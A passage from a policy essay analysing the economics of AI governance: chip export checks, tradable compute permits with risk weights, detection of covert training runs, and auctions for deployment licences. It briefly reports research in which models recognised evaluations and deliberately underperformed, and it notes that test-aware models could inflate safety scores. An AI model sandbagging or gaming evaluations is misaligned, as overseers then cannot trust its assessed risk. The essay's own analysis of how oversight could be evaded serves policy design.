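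The seller's own checks also have limits. Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence that any AI chips had been diverted, and later that Nvidia had repeatedly sampled data centres around the world without finding any. In December 2026 he acknowledged reports of smuggling, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. The House committees were investigating Megaspeed, a former Nvidia customer suspected of diverting chips to China. Both companies deny wrongdoing. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways from Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the Republican majority, says Huang couldn't recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or what checks it had made.

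Inspectors could find every chip in a random sample and still miss a lot of smuggling. If they find all 300 chips in a sample, the 3/*n* rule used for laboratory accidents implies that up to 1% of all chips could still be missing, or 10,000 out of a million. The sample also has to include customers who don't want an inspection. Dan Traficonte, an expert on US-China technology competition, told CBS News that Nvidia could have done everything in its power to track its chips and still missed a sophisticated smuggler.

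The checks in the January rule mostly take place before export. A laboratory can confirm that a chip is no more powerful than the licence allows, but it can't determine where the chip will be a year later. BIS expected only about 100 extra licence applications a year. Reading them takes much less work than tracking the hundreds of thousands of chips they may cover.

After the sale, a server at a known place could check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 5 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. This could show that a chip sold to a data centre in Singapore isn't in Beijing. The check would be much less useful in Hong Kong, which borders the mainland. The chip would also have to identify itself in a way that a smuggler couldn't copy onto another device.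 A chip that stops replying might be switched off, broken or stolen, so someone would have to investigate.

A company can also use chips it does not possess by renting computing power. Dong notes that Chinese companies have been able to do this abroad without breaking export rules, and that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses American cloud services. A location check would not detect this remote use. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that in November 2026 the administration moved to limit chip sales to foreign data centres that plan to give Chinese companies remote access. To enforce such a rule, BIS would have to identify a data centre's customers.

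### For and against licensed sales

Opponents say the government is selling a security control. In 2025 Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, warned that the 15% arrangement signalled to China and America's allies that American principles were "negotiable for the right fee". Criticism sharpened when the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licence files and said that the approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the American defence department has designated as Chinese military companies.

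A Pigouvian fee could make sense for a security risk, but the chip fee was set by negotiating a percentage. If selling a $20,000 chip to a particular buyer would do $50,000 of expected harm, the $5,000 from a 25% fee doesn't make the sale worthwhile. A share of revenue also gives the government a reason to approve doubtful sales. A 25% fee on all the Hopper sales in Nvidia's last reported quarter would have brought the government $600 million.

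The administration's main defence is that American technology benefits when China uses it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a bureau statement that controlled H200 sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Huang had long argued that keeping American companies out of China helps their Chinese competitors, and he valued the Chinese market at about $100 billion a year. Supporters can add that a company with a licensed supply has less reason to pay a smuggler.

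Events in 2026 give little support to the argument about competitors. Beijing restricted H200 imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, so Chinese chip makers kept much of their protection after Washington lifted its own restrictions. The argument about smugglers is better, at least for chips that BIS will license to buyers it approves. But both arguments favour a low charge, because every dollar of duty makes American chips less competitive with Chinese ones and leaves more profit for smugglers. A government that believed them should have accepted Huang's 15% or charged nothing.

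## Tradable permits for computing power

In 2026 several authors proposed tradable permits for compute, the computing work that goes into training or running AI systems. A government would cap compute, and companies would trade the right to use it. Unlike the 25% export fee, the permits would limit how much computing American companies do with chips they already own.

### Three proposals from 2026

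Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* proposes capping the compute used in high-stakes training runs, the long calculations that produce the most powerful AI models. A regulator would decide which runs the cap covers, largely by their size, and set the total compute allowed in each period. Developers could buy permits at auction and trade them. Independent evaluators would assess each developer, and a developer with strong safeguards and a low risk of misuse would need fewer permits for the same run.

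Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose a cap on the computing power that large companies use to answer consumers' requests. They want to cut AI's electricity use and help academics and small companies compete. The cap excludes training because they fear that limiting it would damage research. The government would give permits away so that companies don't move abroad to avoid paying for them.

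The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that Thomas Larsen and colleagues published in July 2026, recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, a proposal it calls Plan A. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) quotes the plan's terms for permits. Countries would cap their production of robots and compute and sell permits to the highest bidders, who could resell them. The revenue would go to citizens as a dividend.

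| Proposal | What the cap limits | Who needs permits | How companies get permits | Main harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christoph | Compute for high-stakes training | Developers of the largest models | Auction and trade, with more permits needed for riskier developers | Misuse and weak safeguards |
| Bornstein and Bedi | Power for consumer use | Companies above a set amount of computing | Free, according to output and efficiency, then trade | Emissions and unequal access |
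| Plan A | Production of compute and robots | Anyone who builds either | Auction and trade | Loss of control over AI, and economic shocks |

Bornstein and Bedi's scheme prices a much smaller harm than the others. They estimate that OpenAI uses about 850,000 kilowatt-hours a day to answer users, and cite an earlier proposal to tax data centres 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour for carbon emissions and air pollution. At that rate OpenAI would owe about $44,000 a day, or $16 million a year. The charge does not measure the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon, and an efficient but dangerous model would earn its owner spare permits to sell.

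The scheme may not limit computing, because a company that performs more computations gets more free permits. The allocation equals the number of computations multiplied by a benchmark for energy per computation and by an adjustment factor, which the government can lower for past violations. Suppose the benchmark is one unit of energy and the factor is one. A company that performs 1,000 computations gets 1,000 permits, and if it uses only 0.8 units per computation, it can sell 200 of them. If it performs 2,000 computations, it gets 2,000 permits.

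Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies would compute less, but they assume that the number of free permits is fixed. In their model, a company's benefit from *x* computations is −*x*^(−*k*), so each extra computation helps less than the one before. If a computation costs *a* and the permit price is *b*, the company performs (*k*/(*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k*+1)) computations. With *k* equal to 1 and *a* and *b* both equal to 0.01, use falls from 10 units without the scheme to about 7. If extra computing brings extra permits, however, a company exactly at the benchmark pays only *a* for another computation and goes back to 10. A more efficient company profits from the permits it receives for each extra computation, so it computes even more.

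Plan A has a firmer cap but lets it rise quickly. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, quotes a limit of fourfold growth a year. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise an interview about the plan, mention one doubling a year, but this may refer to the whole economy. In 2032 the American cap would be 80 million robots and computing power equivalent to 5 billion H100s (an Nvidia chip from 2022). A robot permit would cost about $200,000. If the government sold all 80 million at that price, it would raise $16 trillion, or about $47,000 per American, which is close to the scenario's dividend of $45,000 for that year.

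That price depends entirely on demand under the cap. A robot that cleans hotel rooms needs the same permit as one that builds chip factories. Séb Krier, a critic of the plan, objected that the caps would create "state-administered scarcity rents", meaning profits that exist only because the state limits supply. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that the plan would significantly reduce AI companies' profits. An auction also gives most of the scarcity profit to the public, whereas free permits leave it with the companies.

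The LessWrong reviewer expects the robot cap to be the hardest part of Plan A to negotiate. A limit per person would cut China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to a limit based on current robot numbers. Countries would also have to agree on what counts as a robot. The reviewer would therefore leave robots out of the main agreement for a year or two.

### How risk weights work

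Of these proposals, only Christoph's tries to tie the price to the danger of each developer's work. He compares it with the rules on bank capital. Capital is the funding a bank gets from its shareholders, who take the first losses if borrowers don't repay. Under the Basel standards, which national regulators put into law, banks need more capital for riskier loans.

The regulator multiplies each loan by a risk weight, adds up the results and requires capital equal to a percentage of the total. Suppose the percentage is 10%. A $100 million loan with a weight of 0.5 counts as $50 million, so the bank needs $5 million of capital. With a weight of 1.5, the same loan counts as $150 million and needs $15 million. Compute permits would work the same way. A developer that uses 10 units of compute needs 5 permits if its weight is 0.5 and 20 if its weight is 2.

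The comparison is limited in an important way because a bank keeps its capital and can use it to cover the loss when a loan goes bad, whereas the money a developer spends on permits is no longer available if its model causes a disaster. Risk-weighted permits can discourage dangerous work, but they do not help a judgment-proof firm pay for the harm.

Banks also lowered their risk weights. Some can calculate the weights with their own models, and Mehta (2026) reports in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that they chose favourable assumptions. Regulators responded by setting a floor for a bank's risk-weighted total at 72.5% of what the standard method gives. If the standard method gives $1 billion and the bank's model gives $500 million, the bank must use $725 million. Regulators also rewrote the rules for trading risks from scratch. This is evidence that firms will game risk weights, but Mehta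 doesn't estimate how much capital banks avoided holding by doing so.

He suggests a similar floor for AI. If a standard table gives a developer a weight of 1 and its own assessment gives 0.5, a floor of 72.5% would raise its weight to 0.725. It would need 7.25 permits instead of 5 for 10 units of compute. The floor limits the reward for real safety work as much as the reward for an overly favourable assessment.

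Mehta's own proposal applies what he calls AI safety buffers to models that companies run internally. He multiplies a model's training compute by scores from 0 to 1 for its autonomy and reach. His example is a research assistant trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It scores 0.7 for autonomy because it can use many tools and work for long periods. It scores 0.15 for reach because only about 400 researchers use it, although it can write to software that other systems depend on. The result is 3.15 × 10²⁵ weighted operations, below the strictest tier's threshold of 5 × 10²⁵.

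But the company has disclosed only part of what the model can do, so the scores are uncertain. The autonomy score could be as high as 0.85 and the reach score as high as 0.25. Mehta uses these upper values, which give 6.4 × 10²⁵ and put the model in the strictest tier. His rule of using the upper values, which he calls "opacity is costly", gives companies a reason to disclose more.

The assistant must also undergo 1,000 weighted hours of testing by experts who try to make it misbehave. Experts have spent 1,680 hours on this, but Mehta discounts hours by testers who depend on the company or have limited access to the model. The company's own testers account for 1,200 of those hours, which count as 360, and the weighted total is 588. The model's safety behaviour is also less consistent than required. The company must therefore isolate the model from most networks, stop it from writing to shared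 software, add no new users and pay for an independent evaluation.

These are conditions rather than charges, but a regulator could use the same formula to decide how many permits a model needs. Counting autonomy and reach would bring the price closer to the expected harm than counting compute alone. Under the formula, a model with almost no reach still counts as almost harmless, even though one user might need only one answer from it to make a dangerous virus. Mehta sets a minimum reach score for highly capable models to reduce this problem.

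His scales are also relative. An autonomy score of 1 means as autonomous as the most autonomous system so far. If a rival builds a system twice as autonomous as the current leader, the research assistant's score falls from 0.7 to 0.35, and its owner needs half as many permits for a model that hasn't changed. Mehta considers this movement with the industry an advantage. It may help direct inspectors to the leading companies, but it makes the scale unsuitable for setting a price meant to reflect harm.

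Mehta acknowledges other limits of the banking comparison. Auditors can check a bank's accounts because assets must equal liabilities plus capital, but there is no equivalent check for AI capability. AI also changes within weeks or months, whereas credit booms take years. Testing creates another problem that bank regulators don't have. He cites research in which models recognised that they were being tested and performed below their ability, so a dangerous model could get a low weight even if its developer were honest.

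### When the riskier developer evades

Even accurate risk weights can lead the most dangerous developers to evade the permit system. Suppose two developers each use 10 units of compute, and each permit covers one weighted unit and costs $10 million. The safer developer has a weight of 0.5 and owes $50 million, while the riskier one has a weight of 2 and owes $200 million. If the authorities catch one evader in five and fine it $500 million, the expected fine is $100 million. This is more than the safer developer owes but less than the riskier one owes, so only the safer developer buys its permits.

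Both developers face the same expected fine, but the riskier one needs four times as many permits. The safer one would comply at any price up to $20 million per permit, and the riskier one only up to $5 million. If few others want the unused permits, their price may fall to $5 million and lead the riskier developer to comply again. If other safe developers buy them, the price stays at $10 million, and the regulator supervises the safe companies while the most dangerous one operates outside the cap.

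A fine for each missing permit removes this difference. If the probability of detection is one in five, the fine must be at least $50 million per permit, five times the permit price. An evader with a weight of 2 then faces a fine of $1 billion if caught, or $200 million on average, which equals its permit bill. The fine also improves marginal deterrence, because under a flat fine of $500 million, a company that has decided to evade pays nothing extra for using 100 units instead of 10.

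For developers that couldn't pay $1 billion, the regulator needs better detection. The flat fine would work if the regulator checked everyone often enough to catch 40% of evaders, but the safer developer complies even if the chance of being caught is 10%. If the regulator concentrates its checks on riskier developers, an average of 25% is enough in this example. To do that, it has to know which developers are riskier, and a company that avoids the system also avoids its evaluation.

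Mehta's rule on opacity suggests giving unevaluated companies the highest weight. Under a flat fine, this would make evasion more attractive, because a default weight of 3 would raise the permit bill to $300 million while leaving the expected fine at $100 million. A high default weight works only if companies are fined for each missing permit.

A government could also forbid companies to sell models they trained without permits. In the basic licensing model, an evader keeps its gain *g* even if the authorities catch it. If it loses the gain and also pays the fine *F*, the highest enforceable fee rises from *pF* to *p*(*F* + *g*), where *p* is the detection probability. A riskier developer that expects to earn $1 billion from its model would risk an average loss of $300 million by evading, so it would pay the $200 million for permits. This could be the most effective penalty for a commercial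 developer, but it would do little against a company that wants the model for its own research or has already published the model's parameters.

Bornstein and Bedi mention deposits, which a developer would get back with interest if its model caused no safety problems within a set period. The regulator would already hold the money, so it could collect a penalty even if the company later went bankrupt. But companies that stay outside the system would pay no deposit.

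If none of this is possible, the regulator can narrow the range of weights. With a maximum weight of 1, the riskier developer owes $100 million, just low enough for it to comply. It then has less financial reason to become safer, but inspectors can examine its work and impose conditions.

### Detecting large training runs

The one-in-five chance of detection is invented, and the real chance depends on the size of the run and how the developer organises it. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, calls compute one of the most promising places to check what AI developers do. The most advanced AI needs a great deal of it, and governments could track the hardware or change its design.

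Bornstein and Bedi say that training a leading model takes close to 10²⁷ operations. If each chip performs 400 trillion operations a second in practice and uses 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, a developer needs about 290,000 chips and 400 megawatts to finish in 100 days. That is roughly the output of a medium-sized power station, and an electricity company would notice a new customer of that size.

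An inspector can't tell from electricity records what the chips are doing, because a data centre used to answer customers' questions also uses a lot of power. The records also become less useful if the developer spreads the work across several sites or over a longer period. Ten sites would need about 40 megawatts each, and so would a single site that took 1,000 days. Distributed training, in which distant data centres work on one model and exchange updates, makes it harder to find a project by looking for unusually large buildings.

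A chip registry avoids this problem by recording each chip's owner and location from the moment it leaves the factory. Its weak points are chips sold before the registry began and chips that smugglers divert afterwards. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Plan A would put auditors in data centres and chip factories and keep at least 98.5% of China's chips in monitored sites.

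Whether 98.5% is enough depends on the total number of chips. If a country has 10 million chips like those in the example, 1.5% is 150,000, which could complete the training run in a little over six months. If it has 5 billion, 1.5% is 75 million, which could do the same computing in less than ten hours. The hidden share should shrink as factories make more chips under supervision, but a country with a fast-growing stock would need to keep reducing it.

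Ordinary phones and computers are a smaller worry for now. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports Plan A's estimate that training one leading model would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers. Nobody could link that many in secret. According to the plan, this could change if production of consumer devices grew quickly.

Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, have more detailed records. Christoph points out that they already measure and bill use by the chip-hour. The run in the example takes about 700 million chip-hours, which would cost $1.4 billion at $2 an hour. A customer could split the run among several providers and subsidiaries, so the regulator would have to combine their records and find out who owned each subsidiary. A developer with its own data centres has no outside provider to check its figures.

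Developers can also split a training run to stay below a threshold. If permits are compulsory above 10²⁶ operations, one subsidiary can train a model for 9 × 10²⁵ operations and pass it to another, which continues training under its own name. After eleven such stages the model has had almost 10²⁷ operations, but no subsidiary has reported a run above the threshold. Christoph lists this among the problems his scheme would face. The regulator can count all the compute used to train a model and its earlier versions, but it then needs a reliable history of each model as well as a meter on each data centre.

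*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way to create such records without letting inspectors read everything. Devices on the cables between a data centre and the outside world would calculate a hash of all the data passing through. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The operator would keep the data. Months later, an auditor could demand part of it, confirm that it matches the hash and send it to a secure facility, which would check whether the work complied with the rules.

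This suits the random audits that Christoph wants. Suppose a data centre produces a million records, of which 1,000 come from an unlicensed run, and the auditor checks 5,000 at random. The chance of picking at least one record from that run is more than 99%. If the run leaves only 100 records, the chance falls to 39%. The method also fails if the operator has a cable without a device or can hide messages in permitted traffic. The proposal includes a gateway to remove these hidden messages.

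It is too early to set permit prices on the assumption that such verification systems work. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on a similar approach, presents its design as a first version and invites readers to look for flaws before laboratory testing. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) is fairly optimistic that countries could verify many AI agreements and thinks investment now would make this cheaper. But he expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices such as weapons, so a permit scheme might have to leave out some military uses.

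### Reinforcement learning and use after training

All these methods are better at measuring how much computing a company does than at identifying what the computing is for. This matters for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts it according to the results. Most of the computing can go into the attempts, which look much like ordinary use by customers. Suppose a developer uses 90 units of computing on attempts and 10 on adjusting the model. If the regulator counts only the adjustments as training, the developer needs permits for only a tenth of the computing. It could even run the attempts in a monitored data centre, record them as customer use and make the adjustments elsewhere.

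A model can also become more capable after training if its operator gives it more computing time for each question or runs many copies together. Christoph's cap on training wouldn't limit this. Bornstein and Bedi's cap covers consumer use, so it wouldn't apply to a company that runs a million copies for its own research. Plan A covers both training and use because it counts the hardware, but for the same reason it charges the same for compute used to screen medicines as for compute used to design weapons.

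A charge on use could supplement a training permit. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax, a surcharge on the text and other output that AI companies sell. They want it to protect government revenue as AI replaces workers, and they think governments could enforce it with existing systems for overseeing compute. A sales tax avoids having to separate training from use. But it would track harm even less closely than a training permit does, because instructions for making a nerve agent may be no longer than a harmless answer.

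A combined limit on training and use still isn't enough to catch a determined cheat. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* (2026) argues that checking only the total training compute, or how a data centre divides its work between training and use, would not reveal covert AI development. The post is about rival states, which can't search each other's offices, whereas a national regulator can question employees, demand internal records and reward whistleblowers. Totals may therefore be more useful to a national regulator as a first check.

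### Compute as a measure of harm

The obvious objection to all compute permits is that computing does no harm in itself. A small training run may produce a tool for attacking hospitals, while a much larger one produces a weather model. Christoph accepts that "compute is not harm", but argues that a regulator can count compute, whereas judging what a model can do is subjective. He adds that an imperfect price is better than none.

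He is right that a permit needs a unit the regulator can measure, but his risk weights bring back the judgement that measuring compute was supposed to avoid. In the example, both developers use 10 units of compute, so the entire $150 million difference between their bills comes from the evaluators' opinion of their safeguards, and a dispute about whether a weight should be 0.5 or 2 can't be settled by measuring compute.

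Without weights, the scheme has the same weakness as the sulphur dioxide market, where permits cost the same for tons that did very different damage. Unlike that market, it also becomes less effective as technology improves. A ton of sulphur dioxide does about as much harm after power stations become more efficient, but better methods let AI developers build more capable models with the same compute. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, a fixed cap of 100 units allows as much capability after two years as 400 units did at the start. A cap also encourages developers to find such methods. Bornstein and Bedi think that restrictions on chip exports pushed the Chinese company DeepSeek to find cheaper ways to train and run its models. They welcome the result, but a regulator worried about dangerous capabilities would have to keep tightening the cap.

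Plan A would deal with part of this problem by making AI companies publish their research methods, which would show regulators how quickly compute was becoming more productive. It would also nearly stop increases in AI ability around 2035, so it doesn't rely on the compute cap alone. Even so, fourfold annual growth multiplies chip production by 64 in three years, and the chips remain usable afterwards. The LessWrong review quotes a warning that if the agreement collapsed, this stock would allow a much faster race to superintelligence. The reviewer replies that the risk may depend more on how well people understand AI safety by then, and that the delay would give them time to learn. If the warning is right, the regulator should cap the total stock of chips as well as its growth rate.

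Compute seems better suited to deciding who needs permission than to setting what they pay. A developer about to use 10²⁷ operations is easy to identify in advance, and few companies are large enough to use that much. The regulator can then examine the model and impose conditions. If it also wants to set a price, a few broad risk classes would leave less to argue about than a separate weight for every developer. A threshold still misses small models that do serious harm, and lowering it enough to include them would also bring in thousands of harmless projects.

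## Auctions for the right to build or deploy a dangerous system

A regulator that limits the number of licences must also decide who gets them, and some of the 2026 proposals for compute permits would use an auction to decide. Suppose a regulator wants to issue two licences to deploy a system that finds weaknesses in computer networks, and four developers each want one. A licence is worth $90 million to the first developer, $70 million to the second, $40 million to the third and $30 million to the fourth. With a fixed fee of $35 million, three developers apply, and with a fee of $80 million, only one does. In an auction where the winners pay the highest losing bid, each developer can safely bid what a licence is worth to it. The first two win and pay $40 million each.

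The auction finds the right price and the developers willing to pay the most, without the regulator needing to know anyone's profits. But the same two developers would win even if the first developer's system caused $500 million of harm and the third's caused none.

### Bidding to keep a rival out

When Ukraine became independent, it inherited a Soviet nuclear arsenal that included 176 intercontinental missiles. Several countries wanted to buy weapons or nuclear material. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but feared they would spread. Ukraine sold to nobody and began to dismantle them. In 1994 it received $350 million in American economic aid and another $350 million for the dismantling.

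*How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) shows why this can be a seller's most profitable strategy. In the paper's model, each bidder gains from winning and loses if a rival wins, and the loss depends on which rival it is. In an invented example, three AI developers bid for a single exclusive licence. The figures are in millions of dollars.

| Winner | Winner's gain | Loss to A | Loss to B | Loss to C | Net gain |
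|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | – | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| B | 50 | 10 | – | 50 | −10 |
| C | 10 | 20 | 15 | – | −25 |

In an ordinary auction with rising bids, B will pay up to $90 million to beat A, because it would gain $50 million by winning and lose $40 million if A won. A will pay up to $70 million to beat B, and C will pay up to $60 million. B therefore wins at about $70 million, although the licence is worth more to A. B pays $20 million more than it earns from the licence, but it would have lost $40 million if A had won. A high bid can come from a company that expects large profits or from one that expects large losses if a competitor wins.

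The seller can earn more by keeping the licence. It asks each developer for slightly less than the loss that developer would suffer if the rival it fears most won. Those losses are $20 million for A, $40 million for B and $50 million for C. If all three pay, the seller collects almost $110 million and issues no licence. If one refuses, the seller gives the licence to the rival that developer fears most, so each developer prefers to pay.

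Jehiel and colleagues prove that no seller can earn more than *W* + max(0, *N*), where *W* is the sum of the bidders' worst fears and *N* is the largest net gain from any sale. Here *W* is 110 and every net gain is negative, so selling would reduce revenue. If the seller used the same threats to charge A 80 for the licence and C 20 for not selling to B, it would earn only 100. The seller issues a licence only if the winner gains more than the other bidders lose, and this rule also gives the best outcome for the seller and bidders combined.

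A public regulator could hardly raise money this way, since it would be threatening to license a company's rival unless the company paid. The threat also has to be credible, so if B refused to pay, the regulator would have to give A a licence that does more harm than good. And the developers must be unable to pay one another, or they could often agree on a cheaper deal among themselves.

The result gets worse when the seller doesn't know how much harm each bidder would do. A bidder doesn't suffer the harm it causes, so that harm doesn't affect what it will pay, and Jehiel and colleagues show that the seller can only use the average harm. In their numerical example, two bidders each have a gain from winning and a harm they would do to the other, which are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The seller earns the most by selling only to a bidder whose gain is above 0.75, and it charges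 0.375 even to a bidder with no chance of winning. On these assumptions, about 12% of sales do more harm to the loser than good to the winner, and in 28% of auctions the seller keeps the object although selling it to the higher bidder would have done more good than harm.

### Harm to people who don't bid

In this model, everyone who can be harmed is a potential buyer, but the patients of a hospital that an AI system attacks would not be at the auction. Parker, Maayan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Audited Auctions* that when victims don't bid, the harm from a standard auction has no upper limit, because the winner's bid doesn't reflect it at all. They study online advertising, where letting the victims bid wouldn't help much, because it would put poor people at a disadvantage and because people can't tell whether a message is worth their attention until they have given it.

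A regulator that could estimate each bidder's harm would subtract it from their bid before comparing bids. Suppose one developer would gain 100 and do 80 of harm, while another would gain 90 and do 20. An ordinary auction gives the licence to the first developer at the second's bid of 90, for a net benefit of 20. After the subtraction, the bids are 20 and 70, so the second developer wins. It pays 20 for its own harm plus the rival's net bid of 20, and the net benefit is 70. Government revenue falls from 90 to 40, so a finance ministry would probably prefer the ordinary auction.

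In Parker and colleagues' auction, the auctioneer audits some of the bidders afterwards instead of requiring an estimate of harm in advance. It fines the audited bidders according to the harm they cause, and scales up the fines to make up for the bidders it doesn't audit. The most harmful bidders then expect to lose money and stay out, while those who remain still have reason to bid honestly. They estimate that such audits of political advertisements on one large platform would bring a gain of $1 million to $10 million a month, a figure Parker and colleagues call illustrative.

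This could work for advertisements because each one does limited harm. A developer whose system causes a disaster may not be able to pay the fine, and an auction tends to favour such developers. Suppose two companies would each earn $100 million from a licence and have a one-in-ten chance of causing $500 million of damage, for which they would be liable. A company that could pay in full expects to owe $50 million on average, so it bids up to $50 million. A company that can lose at most $100 million expects to lose only $10 million, so it bids up to $90 million and wins. A developer that underestimates its system's danger will also outbid one that estimates it correctly.

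### When the keenest buyers do the most harm

An auction is more likely to pick dangerous winners if the bidders willing to pay the most also tend to cause the most harm. A cloud company may bid high because it has millions of ordinary customers, and it has a reputation to protect. A criminal group may also bid high if it plans to profit from harm by extorting money from its victims. Regulators will rarely have good data on which pattern is more common.

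Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, asks what a regulator should do without such data. The paper shares its title with Weitzman's comparison of fees and caps but deals with a different kind of uncertainty. In Kang's model, operators differ in how much of an activity they want and in how much harm they do per unit. The regulator knows the pattern of demand and the average harm per unit, *μ*, but not which operators do the harm. It can choose any price schedule, including one where the price rises with quantity, and judges each by the worst case that fits what it knows.

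For harmful activities, Kang proves two results:

- If keener buyers tend to do less harm per unit, the best policy is a flat tax of *μ* per unit.
- If they tend to do more harm, or if the regulator doesn't know, the best policy is a ceiling on how much each operator may buy, with no tax below it.

The proof starts from the fact that, under any price schedule, operators buy according to what they want, regardless of the harm they do, so keener buyers buy at least as much as others. In the worst case, the harm comes entirely from whoever buys the most, so the regulator can reduce it only by lowering the largest purchase. Restricting smaller buyers too would make them worse off without improving the worst case. If the regulator knows that keener buyers tend to do less harm, the worst case is that everyone does the same harm per unit, and the ordinary Pigouvian fee is right.

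In an invented example, three operators would use 2, 6 and 10 units of computing without restrictions. Each operator's gain from another unit falls by $1 million with every unit it uses and reaches zero at those amounts. The harm averages $2 million per unit across the operators, so if one of them does all the harm, it does $6 million per unit. A tax of $2 million per unit cuts their use to 0, 4 and 8 units. A ceiling of 5 units for each operator cuts it to 2, 5 and 5, so total use is 12 units under both policies. The table shows the operators' gains before tax, minus the harm, in millions of dollars.

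| Who does the harm | No restriction | Tax of $2 million | Ceiling of 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the keenest operator | 10 | 16 | 27 |
| All three equally | 34 | 40 | 33 |
| Only the least keen operator | 58 | 64 | 45 |

The ceiling is much better in the first row and worse in the other two. The regulator finds the best ceiling by lowering it until the next cut would cost the restricted operators as much as the harm it prevents. At 5 units, one restricted operator would gain $1 million from another unit and the other would gain $5 million. Together these gains equal the $6 million of harm in the worst case.

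An auction of 12 permits would give the same result as the tax. The clearing price would be $2 million and the keenest operator would again hold 8 units, so the auction has the same weakness in the worst case. The regulator could remove that weakness by capping each bidder at 5 permits, but in this example the price would then fall to zero.

Harm often comes from a small minority of heavy users, so planning for the worst case may be less pessimistic than it seems. Kang cites a finding that 8% of American drinkers consume 51% of the alcohol. A regulator with somewhat better information could choose a policy between the two. When an activity benefits others and the regulator knows the highest and lowest possible benefit per unit, the best policy is a subsidy with two rates. The counterpart for harms would presumably be a low charge up to a certain quantity and a high one beyond it.

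The model is less useful for AI hazards where nobody can estimate even the average harm. A ceiling per operator also doesn't stop a single user who needs very little computing to cause a disaster. For an all-or-nothing licence, a quantity limit can only be a ban. Before holding an auction, a regulator would therefore do well to exclude applicants with weak safeguards or too few assets to pay for the damage they might cause. If it screens well, the highest remaining bidders are more likely to have the most useful plans.

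### Competing on safety

*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes an auction in which developers compete on compliance with safety rules rather than money. The regulator announces a minimum safety score and a deadline. Each developer chooses how much to spend on making its model safer, then submits it. The regulator rejects models below the minimum and pairs the rest at random. Every model that meets the minimum may be deployed, and the safer one in each pair also earns its developer a bonus, such as a tax credit or a faster review.

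A developer's bid is the money it spends on safety, none of which goes to the government. Economists call this kind of auction "all-pay" because the developer doesn't get the money back even if the regulator rejects its model.

With only a minimum score, every developer that takes part spends just enough to pass, so the bonus is there to give them a reason to spend more. Let *m* be the cost of reaching the minimum score, *v* the value of the bonus to a particular developer, and *F*(*z*) the share of participating developers that value the bonus at less than *z*. If everyone else follows the same rule, the developer does best by spending *m* + *vF*(*v*) − ∫₀ᵛ *F*(*z*) d*z*. This is more than *m* for any developer that values the bonus at all.

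Suppose reaching the minimum costs $50 million, and the developers' valuations of the bonus are spread evenly from zero to $20 million. The formula then gives spending of 50 + *v*²/40, in millions of dollars. A developer that values the bonus at $10 million spends $52.5 million. It beats half its rivals, so it gains $5 million on average from spending the extra $2.5 million. A developer that values the bonus at $20 million spends $60 million and is sure to win.

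In simulations, Bornstein and colleagues found that their auction raised compliance by 20% and participation by 15% compared with a minimum score alone. The simulated developers valued approval and the bonus differently, and none valued the bonus more than approval. Participation hardly changed when the minimum score was very cheap or very expensive to reach.

The 20% gain is in compliance spending, and nobody measured whether any AI model became safer. The 15% gain in participation comes from the money on offer, and a bonus for every developer that passed would also attract more of them. Developers in the economic model can't deploy without approval, so those who don't take part stay out of the market. Higher participation therefore means that more AI models reach the public, not that fewer developers evade the rules. For a dangerous type of system, this could increase total harm even if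 each AI model were somewhat safer.

The proposal also depends on the assumption that the regulator can give each model a single safety score that rises with spending. Bornstein and colleagues tested this on image classifiers that guess a person's gender. As they raised the share of training pictures showing a racial minority from 5% to 50%, a measure of unequal error rates between racial groups fell from 22.6 to 9.4. More balanced data cost more and made the classifier fairer, so the assumption held. But researchers can measure error rates directly by showing the classifier pictures with known answers, and they have no comparable way to measure the chance that a model helps someone build a weapon.

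Bornstein and colleagues cite the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that grades AI companies, as evidence that scoring is practical. Its grade averages experts' opinions on matters ranging from user privacy to extreme risks. But an average can reward the wrong model. If one model scores 90 for privacy and 40 for weapons safeguards, and another scores 60 for both, the first wins by 65 to 60. A regulator could prevent this by setting a separate minimum for each serious hazard and letting developers compete only above those minimums.

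Developers will also spend money on whatever raises the score. Some of it may go into preparing a model for the test, and this problem is worse when models can recognise a test. A minimum passing score creates the same problem, but the developer stops spending once it has passed, whereas in a contest it has a reason to continue. If the scores are very noisy, the incentive to spend more weakens because luck decides the winner in most pairs.

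A later version of the paper covers repeated auctions and tests with a few grades instead of a continuous score, but it leaves the evaluation method to future work. It suggests that the regulator could examine the models itself and enforce honesty through audits and legal threats. Competition on safety therefore seems promising for properties that a regulator can already test well, such as resistance to a standard set of attacks. For catastrophic risks, I would rely on fixed conditions until the scores have a better record of predicting real failures.

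### Few bidders and unused permits

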